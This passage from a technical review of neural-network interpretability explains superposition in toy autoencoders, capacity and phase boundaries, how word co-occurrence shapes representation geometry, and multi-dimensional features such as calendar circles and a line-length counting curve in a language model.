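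In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps, and the only way to reach 2m is with m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. Storing more features creates some positive overlaps, and the model has to use negative offsets to suppress the resulting interference. In a pentagon, for example, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours. An offset of −0.31 would remove this interference completely, but it would also lower the reading of the active feature by 0.31. In the trained models, the offset is slightly negative and the directions are longer to compensate.

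### When a feature shares a dimension

Each feature thus gets a dimension of its own, shares one, or gets none. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, like those that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. For the smallest case, two features and one dimension, they fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten models for each combination. They compared the results with three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, or storing both as an opposed pair.

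A short calculation gives the boundary between the candidates. Let the second feature have importance I, with I at most 1. Dropping it and reporting its average costs I times its variance, which is I(p/3 − p²/4). The opposed pair makes errors only when both features are active. The readout then returns the difference between the two values for the larger feature and zero for the smaller one, so both errors equal the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, which makes the total cost (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is cheaper when

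p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The threshold is 0.57 for two equally important features, and 0.16 if the second is a tenth as important as the first. For the features in the first section, which were always 0 or 1, the same comparison gave 1/3. The boundary therefore depends on how a feature's values are distributed and how often it is active. The two loss curves cross there, so the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other.

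Such a calculation covers only the candidates someone thought to include. Shi and colleagues cite a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, that calculates the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without offsets and finds a further regime. When both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 1/√2, so the model stores a blend of the two features even though they are independent. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates but left out the one in which all three features share the space. The boundaries for larger ReLU models come from measurements on trained networks. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced the opposed pair exactly and the large-scale phase structure statistically, but did not test the more elaborate shapes.

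### Capacity, pairs and polygons

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (the sum, over all features j including i itself, of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²).

Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality. It equals 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and falls as overlaps grow. A dropped feature has capacity 0.

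The capacities sum to at most m. Cᵢ is the square of the i-th entry in row i of the Gram matrix, divided by the row's squared length. The Gram matrix has rank at most m, so its rows span a subspace of at most m dimensions. Let P be the orthogonal projection matrix onto this subspace. The i-th entry of row i is the row's inner product with the unit vector along the i-th coordinate axis. Because the row lies in the subspace, this inner product is at most the row's length times the length of the unit vector's projection. Cᵢ is therefore at most the squared length of that projection, which is the diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of P sum to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities sum to at most m.

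For directions of length 1, the regular shapes give simple fractions:

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Overlaps with the other directions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposed pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 |
| tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

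In every row, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, so none of these shapes wastes any.

Elhage and colleagues found these fractions in a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly. In that range, the features formed opposed pairs. The capacities of individual features clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8, the value for the square antiprism, a three-dimensional shape with eight corners.

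The model built its 30-dimensional arrangement from small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Five charges on an ordinary sphere, for example, settle into a triangle with an opposed pair at right angles to it. If five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have capacity 3/5. The trained model instead had features with capacities of 2/3 and 1/2, as expected from separate triangles and pairs. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, which limits how much interference can add up when several features are active.

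Unequal features distort the shapes. Starting from a pentagon of features that were each active 5 percent of the time, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer. Its neighbours moved towards it, and when it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposed features, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each model several times and kept the best result.

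*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proves that regular polygons are critical points of the toy model's loss when the hidden space has two dimensions. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so training that arrived exactly there would stop. But a critical point need not be a minimum, and the proof does not extend to the mixture of shapes in 30 dimensions.

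### An exact solution and the kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues changed the task to one they could solve exactly. Their network computes a single number from the features, whereas the 2022 model reproduces them. The target is v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + … , where fᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. Each of the network's m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares plus an offset.

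The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is the average of their fourth power (for other variances, one divides by the variance squared). A Gaussian variable has kurtosis 3, and a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally large has a higher one. With the best offset, the average loss is

(κ − 1) × the sum of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 × the sum, over all i ≠ j, of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

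The first term is the error on the squares in the target. The second comes from products fᵢfⱼ, which are absent from the target but appear in the output when directions overlap. A higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first term, so the penalty for overlap is relatively small.

If each direction has its best length, giving feature i slightly more capacity reduces the loss at the rate

2 × [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]².

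When κ is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows. Capacity then has diminishing returns, and the best solution can divide dimensions among features until their rates are equal. When κ is below 3, the rate rises with Cᵢ, so the best solution gives each of the m most important features a full dimension and the rest nothing.

A feature that is uniform between −a and a with probability p, and zero otherwise, has kurtosis 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If its nonzero values are always +a or −a, the kurtosis is 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. A variable with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, has kurtosis 6 even though it is almost never exactly zero. Sharing can therefore help in this model even when features are rarely exactly zero.

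The solution also gives exact phase boundaries. For example, with six features, three neurons, uniform nonzero values and p = 0.1, κ is 18. If five features have importance 1, the sixth gets no capacity when its importance is below 0.18 and a full dimension when it is above 2.1. Between those values, it shares dimensions with other features. At κ = 3, the two boundaries meet at 1, so the feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension when its importance passes 1.

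The quadratic model uses all its capacity, as the pairs and polygons do, but arranges the directions differently. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any set of directions whose capacities sum to m splits into mutually perpendicular blocks. Within each block, the directions form a tight frame, the evenly spread arrangement from the previous section, and a feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. The ReLU model forms many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles, while the quadratic model puts all features that share dimensions into one large block with no regular shape. The quadratic model's best solution already makes squared length proportional to capacity, so using a single block does not increase its loss. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the ReLU model's loss is lower with lengths that a single block would not allow.

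They also trained both kinds of model with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations. Their own model kept the same general pattern with all three: an abrupt switch for common features and gradual sharing for rare ones. In the reconstruction model, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region. With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction model sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This never happened in their own model.

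### The best arrangement and the one training finds

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, kept the reconstruction task but replaced the ReLU with an odd power q, such as the cube, removed the offsets, and let feature values be positive or negative. They measured how far the loss can fall below that of a model that always outputs zero. With perpendicular directions, the reduction is at most of order pm. With overlapping directions, it can reach order pmᑫ if there are more than mᑫ features and p is below about 1/mᑫ. For the cube and ten dimensions, this means about a thousand features instead of ten, up to a constant factor.

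The gain comes from an algebraic identity. The q-th power of the inner product of two vectors equals the inner product of two longer vectors with mᑫ entries each, where each entry is a product of q entries of the original vector. The readout therefore behaves like a linear one in a space of mᑫ dimensions. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds differ, so the true size of the gain is unknown. The proof uses directions built with the algebra of finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such structured directions.

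Training can also make features share neurons when sharing brings no benefit. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Their research post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in a tied ReLU autoencoder without offsets. Each input contains exactly one active feature, and the loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

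Reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions overlap positively. One neuron per feature meets this condition, but so do two features on the same neuron with opposite signs. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Reducing reconstruction error increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero until each feature has weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its weight started largest.

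In a network with m neurons and d features, two given features have their largest initial weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights shrinks away. If the signs differ, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay on the neuron. The signs differ in half of the collisions, and there are about d²/2 pairs of features, so roughly d²/(4m) neurons end up with two features. For 256 features, this predicts 64 such neurons at a width of 256 and four at a width of 4,096. The trained networks followed the formula fairly closely. Preventing these collisions by adding neurons would take a width of order d².

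The result assumes that two features are never active together, so they can share a neuron without increasing the loss. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes co-occurred. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but argued that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice. They had not measured how the number of shared neurons depends on co-occurrence.

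These accidental pairs meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, so finding an opposed pair in a trained network does not show that the network ran out of dimensions.

### From toy models to language models

Even with the architecture and task fixed, the starting point affects which arrangement training selects. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting training with negative offsets, on average, made neurons about as specialised as the best L1 penalty did, at a similar task loss. Unlike the penalty, the negative offsets don't change which solutions have the lowest loss, only where training begins.

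Across the toy models, very important features generally get their own dimensions, unimportant ones are not represented, and sufficiently sparse features in between can share dimensions. But changing the task and loss replaces small polygons of features with one large block, and changing the distribution of feature values moves the boundary at which sharing begins. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the shapes they found seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly specific to their model.

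A language model differs from the toy models in all these respects. Its loss measures how well it predicts the next token, not how well one layer reconstructs a list of features. Many later components read the residual stream, each with its own weights, so the readout directions need not match the directions that store the features. Without a list of the model's features, nobody can calculate their frequency, importance or kurtosis. Predicting that a language model arranges its features in pairs or pentagons would require a separate argument that its training penalises interference as the toy loss does, and that gradient descent reaches the arrangement with the lowest loss.

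## How correlations between concepts shape their arrangement

The features in the toy models above were independent, but concepts in real text occur together. A passage that mentions December is more likely than average to mention Christmas. Researchers have found clusters of related features in trained language models, and months arranged in a circle in calendar order. If interference were only noise, a network should instead keep the directions of related concepts apart. Prieto and colleagues propose that both patterns arise because interference between correlated features can improve their reconstruction.

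### Two correlated features in one dimension

In the earlier example, two features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p. Their correlation ρ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always equal. The opposed pair fails when both features are active, which happens with probability p² + ρp(1−p), so a positive correlation lowers the R² of the ReLU readout to 1 − p/(1−p) − ρ.

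The network could instead give both features the same direction, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The reading for each feature is then (f₁ + f₂)/2, which is exact when the features agree and off by 1/2 when only one is active. Its R² is (1 + ρ)/2. For p = 0.1, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Correlation ρ | R² of the opposed pair | R² of the common direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
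| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.95 |

For very rare features, the common direction becomes better at a correlation of 1/3. When both features are active, interference from the other feature raises each reading from 1/2 to 1. However, when only one feature is active, no readout can determine which one it is.

The arrangement of features depends on more than their correlation. In the 2022 toy model, features that are always active together but have separate values get perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room they end up side by side, and if they are also common, they merge into a single direction. Shi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the whole distribution of feature values and on the training objective. Merging loses little information only if the features differ little.

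### When interference carries the signal

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. When the data are feature values, each direction is a pattern such as "more winter words and fewer summer words than usual". Each eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is the variance along one of these directions. If only a few eigenvalues are nonzero, the matrix has low rank, and a few patterns account for all the variation in the features.

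For an autoencoder without a ReLU, a classical result gives the best directions. They make the Gram matrix equal to the projection onto the top m principal components. Measure each feature from its average, and let εᵢ be the error left in the reconstruction of feature i. Since the reconstruction is the signal ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference,

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − εᵢ.

If the covariance has rank m or less, the projection loses nothing and every εᵢ is zero. The interference then adds exactly the part of the signal that is missing because the feature's direction is shorter than 1.

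For example, suppose the twelve months have directions in a plane, spaced 30 degrees apart, each with squared length 1/6. Two months separated by an angle θ then overlap by cos(θ)/6. If the months' values follow a cosine around the year, peaking at some date, a linear readout recovers every month's value exactly, even though a month's own direction supplies only one sixth of its reading and the other eleven supply the rest. If all twelve months are equally active, their directions sum to zero. "December" alone therefore boosts a word such as "Christmas" that points the same way, but a passage that lists every month does not.

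The total squared error of the best linear code is the sum of the eigenvalues after the m-th. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, this gives the earlier limit of m/d on the average R². The average R² can exceed that limit when features are correlated, because the first m components then hold more than m/d of the variance.

Correlations also break the independence assumption in the average-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. If features with positively overlapping directions tend to be active together, their contributions add up instead of mostly cancelling. This helps reconstruct "Christmas" when the word is present, but can also make "Christmas" appear active when the passage mentions only December.

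### Why weight decay favours projection

Weight decay is a training penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A network that filters interference with a ReLU and still outputs active features at nearly full strength needs feature directions of length about 1, so the squared weights for d features sum to about d.

For the projection, the squared lengths of the directions sum to only m, because they are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for the projection and about 10,000 for the other arrangement. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect weight decay, which penalizes this sum, and a tight bottleneck to push even a ReLU network towards the projection.

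The comparison is fair only if both solutions reconstruct the data about equally well, which requires a covariance close to low rank. Prieto and colleagues do not derive the point at which one solution becomes better than the other. A network can also combine the two, with overlaps that follow the correlations in the data and a ReLU with a negative offset that removes the remaining harmful interference.

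Their first experiment used twelve artificial features arranged around a circle. Each sample starts from a point on the circle, and features near that point are likely to be active. With the default settings, about four of the twelve are active at a time, so the features are strongly correlated but not especially sparse.

Without a ReLU, the autoencoder reproduced the circle from the leading principal components. With a ReLU, it did the same below six dimensions, then switched to opposed pairs from six to ten. Six is the smallest width that fits twelve features in perpendicular opposed pairs, so the autoencoder switched as soon as it could use filtering for all of them. At twelve dimensions, each feature had a direction perpendicular to the rest, and the circle disappeared from the weights. Results were similar for features correlated along a figure of eight or over a sphere. The two autoencoders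 arranged these features alike at two and three dimensions, but differently at larger widths.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For their main experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained tied ReLU autoencoders, like those of the 2022 toy model, on about 1.6 million samples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features are the collection's 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in them. The data have the correlations of real text, and the full list of features is known.

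At width 200, the word directions clustered in a two-dimensional map into categories such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at width 800 and returned with weight decay, as expected from the norm argument.

But even poorly reconstructed words, with an R² below 0.3, clustered by meaning. The model of width 200 placed terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology in separate parts of a science cluster, although it could not recover many of them accurately. The poorly reconstructed words fail the recovery condition in the definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues use. Their directions indicate the topic of a passage more reliably than which word occurred in it.

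A more direct test compares how well a word is reconstructed in real passages and when it is the only active feature. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero alone. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained it. "Christmas" alone reached only 0.2 against a target of 1, and much of the rest came from words such as "December". When similar contexts appeared without the target word, the ReLU and negative offsets suppressed false positives, but these offsets also weaken the reconstruction of "Christmas" in an unusual context.

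In a model of width 1,000, the months' directions formed a circle in their first two principal components. PCA on the months' occurrences in the raw data gave the same circle. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two of their directions were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. Features with almost separate dimensions and negligible interference would also meet it. The comparison with and without context is stronger evidence that interference helps.

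Words in the same network can be in different regimes. In a model of width 800, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. Presumably neither kind of readout reached the threshold for the remaining words, about 5,400 of them. As the width increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. A replication on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, again produced semantic clusters, along with a circle for the days of the week.

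### Features that carry values

Circles and maps can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a discrete property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this token is the word cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function can compute from the activation vector, such as a city's latitude. Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that a representation can encode a feature's continuous value as well as its presence.

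Prieto and colleagues produced value-coding features by training a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of large US cities. Each pair appeared only once across the training and test data, so no two cities were correlated. Subtracting the cities' coordinates solves the task, and the network learned to represent those coordinates. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the coordinate subspace of the city vectors, and to 22 percent when they removed that subspace. In a second network, trained to add numbers modulo 113, the numbers lay on circles because the network used their sines and cosines. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when the researchers kept only the subspace containing these sines and cosines, and to 3 percent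 when they removed it.

These shapes do not require superposition. The map consists of the possible values of two features, longitude and latitude, rather than a thousand overlapping city features. But the same vectors can satisfy both definitions. On a circle of months, a linear classifier can detect December, and a linear function can return the cosine of the time of year. Prieto and colleagues propose investigating why a shape exists by checking whether it matches how often the features are active together. In a language model, this requires first knowing what the features are and how often that happens.

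### Deriving the geometry from word co-occurrence

Other researchers have derived similar shapes for word vectors without starting from superposition. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear in the same window of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a result that such models learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

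Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ( ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ).

An entry is zero if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

They assume that for two months the entry depends only on the time between them. Shifting every month by the same amount then leaves the matrix unchanged, and any matrix with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves around the year as its eigenvectors. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with time, the waves with n cycles per year have an amplitude roughly proportional to

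1/√(1 + (πσn)²),

where σ is the decay time in half-years. The once-a-year sine and cosine are the largest, so the first two principal components show a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Similar arguments give open, rippled curves for historical years and approximate maps for places.

This derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to keep every eigenvector of M that matters. It therefore doesn't need a bottleneck or weight decay, which both encourage the circle in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders.

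Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia statistics for 25,000 words, then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". Together, these seasonal words produce large eigenvalues that barely change when a few month-to-month entries are removed. Checking only how often the months co-occur with each other could therefore miss the cause of their arrangement.

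Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same approach to trees of concepts, such as organism, animal and bird. They assume that co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance in the tree. In a balanced binary tree, swapping the two branches below a node leaves the matrix unchanged, so the eigenvectors can contrast one branch with the other. They prove that the leading contrasts run from coarse to fine, so that, for example, plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

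The researchers tested the prediction on trees from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the leading directions matched the prediction much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the word labels. The theory ignores random variation in co-occurrence, and the tests exclude words with several meanings in the candidate set.

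### From word counts to next-token prediction

The autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues puts all the words from 20 lines or paragraphs into one vector, where "December" and "Christmas" are active together. A transformer has a separate vector for every token, and its training determines how much of the surrounding text each vector carries. The transformer may also have to keep the two words distinct because they lead to different continuations, even if merging them would give a good reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained on WikiText-103, but its task at each position was to identify the words that had already appeared, which is still a form of reconstruction.

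In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyze a table with a row for each word and a column for each context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and they then subtract each column's average. As the penalty on the model's weights goes to zero, its word and context vectors approach directions given approximately by the table's singular vectors, which are analogous to principal components. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the first of these vectors separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

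These directions depend on which words can follow a context, but not on how often they do. An earlier analysis, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), likewise finds that contexts followed by similar sets of words align whatever the words' frequencies. The word2vec derivations, by contrast, use those frequencies. Four derivations of semantic structure thus rest on different assumptions:

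| Derivation | Assumption about the data | Assumption about width | Predicted arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto and colleagues | word covariance is close to low rank | far fewer dimensions than features | top principal components |
| Karkada and colleagues | co-occurrence depends on distance in time or space | at least the rank of M | waves, slowest first |
| Nava and Wyart | co-occurrence falls with distance in a tree | at least the rank of M | branches, coarsest first |
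| Zhao and Thrampoulidis | only some words follow each context | at least the size of the vocabulary | singular vectors of the table of continuations |

The last derivation uses the right objective for a language model, but it doesn't cover the usual case, in which the vocabulary is many times larger than the model's width. It also lets each context's vector take any value, whereas a transformer has to compute all these vectors with the same weights. The proof that the table determines the directions covers only symmetric cases, but experiments support the claim in other cases.

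Structured directions can also form without the pressures in the weight-norm argument. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and other networks to memorise the edges of artificial graphs. Nodes on the same path acquired similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. The networks could instead have stored the edges as a lookup table, with unrelated vectors for the nodes.

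In wide models, this happened without weight decay or dropout, which both restrict a network during training. The lookup table was also easier to find. On small graphs, gradient descent reached it in two steps but took about a hundred to reach the geometric solution. For sparse graphs, the lookup table's squared norm is at most about twice that of the geometric solution, so a preference for small weights favours the geometric solution modestly at best. In a simplified two-layer network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting tokens, which favours the leading eigenvectors of the graph. They leave the cause in transformers open. Clusters in a language model therefore don't show that the model lacked room or that weight decay produced them.

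### Co-occurrence and direction in large models

Measurements on trained models show that features active together tend to have similar directions, but the size of the effect is less clear. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) examined a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2b, another small Google model. The researchers grouped the latents once by how often they were active in the same 256-token block and once by the angles between their directions. Latents for code and mathematics formed a group of their own, and the two groupings agreed by 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but with so many latents, even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance.

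*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) measures how strongly co-activation and overlap are related in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. Across pairs of dictionary directions, their correlation was 0.28, so co-activation accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in overlap. The co-activation matrix also lacked the small set of dominant components that the argument for constructive interference relies on.

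The two results are compatible, since broad groups can match even when individual pairs are hard to predict. But both studies measure the directions of sparse autoencoder latents, which depend on the autoencoder's training as well as on the model. *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes that the reconstruction objective alone may produce some positive correlation between co-activation and overlap.

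## Concepts that occupy curves, planes and hierarchies

Co-occurrence explains some of the shapes in a hidden space, but those shapes also cast doubt on whether concepts should be described as single directions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post by Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the positions of SAE directions contain information that the superposition hypothesis leaves out.

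Mendel argues that reassigning a layer's features to arbitrary, nearly perpendicular directions would leave the layer with less information and make it less usable by the rest of the model. If superposition were the whole explanation, the new layer would be equally good. In the original layer, the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and two-dimensional maps of SAE directions place related latents together. A researcher with a perfect SAE of 100 million latents could describe each latent exactly, and explain that every activation vector is a weighted sum of the matching directions, without explaining either pattern.

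Adding the Gram matrix to the list would determine the arrangement, but for 100 million latents the matrix has 10¹⁶ entries, which would also need an explanation. The superposition hypothesis does not predict which features overlap, though the later co-occurrence theories in the previous section predict part of the matrix.

Mendel suspected that such structure was everywhere. Circles are easy to see because they fit in a plane, and researchers already knew that small networks use them for modular addition. A member of the team that found the weekday circle replied that interesting shapes had seemed rare. Among about 2,000 groups of latents from the language model Mistral 7B, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. But the team inspected two dimensions at a time, which could have hidden more complicated shapes. Shi and colleagues still consider it undetermined how common curved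 and multi-dimensional representations are.

### When a feature needs several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to each input on which it is active. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it meets either of two conditions:

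- Its coordinates split into two statistically independent parts. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- Its points split into two separate sets, one of which occupies fewer dimensions. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example.

A continuous circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are dependent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. No sizeable part of the circle fits in one dimension either, because a line contains at most two of its points.

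Real activations meet such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the mutual information between the two coordinates, a measure of their dependence, at the rotation that makes it smallest. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. As the band narrows, this share shrinks to zero for a continuous circle but stays at least 2/7 for seven equally common points on a circle, because a line can pass through two of them. Taken literally, the second condition would therefore make seven exact points reducible.

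Engels and colleagues also restate the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of sparse, irreducible features that far outnumber the dimensions of the space. Each feature has its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from the concepts' possible values. Time is a line, for example, and places lie on a plane or a sphere. Let zⱼ be the value of concept j, and let the function φⱼ turn that value into a vector. The network represents the concepts in superposition if

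h = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η,

where η depends only on the rest of the input's meaning. If φⱼ is continuous and gives different values different vectors, those vectors form a representation manifold, a curve or surface along which the concept varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every φⱼ multiplies a fixed direction by a number.

Modell's definition of superposition requires the concepts' contributions to add, but not sparsity, overlap or a shortage of dimensions, so two concepts in perpendicular planes satisfy it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the dimensions of the concepts' subspaces sum to more than the width of the layer.

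### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted them along their principal components. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The first principal component usually measured activation strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

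Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having both circles, so a circle alone is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

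For the two better models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, and let the model continue. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. When they tried other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

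The plane found through SAE latents gave similar results. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation within this plane lowered the score of the original answer relative to the new one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, moving it within the SAE plane lowered the relative score by 2.32 on average, while moving it within the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. These results make it less likely that the circle was an artefact of fitting a map to 49 prompts.

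These results show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer when the rest of the activation is uninformative. In ordinary use, the model may also rely on information outside the plane. The experiment cannot rule this out, because averaging the other dimensions removes any additional copy of the day. The results also do not establish which arithmetic later layers perform.

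### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a model computing with a curve. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. If lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out the current line's length, compare it with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits.

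A linear readout recovers the character count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, but the counts don't lie along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variation. Ten latents in a learned dictionary respond to overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Combining the two or three latents active at each count reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

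The model uses the curve in several steps:

1. Attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens on the line. Each contributes part of the curve, because no single head produces enough variation to create all of it.
2. Other heads compare the current count with the line width. Their weights rotate one counting curve relative to the other, so the inner product is large when a certain number of characters remains. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.
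3. The model places the remaining space and the length of the planned next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A linear boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

A simplified version with circles shows why the rotation helps. Represent the count c and the line width L as unit vectors at angles ct and Lt, where t is a fixed angle per character. Rotate the count's vector by a further angle st and take the inner product:

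cos((L − c − s)t).

Within one turn of the circle, the inner product is largest when s characters remain. If c and L were both represented as multiples of one shared direction, the inner product would be proportional to cL, which is not a function of their difference.

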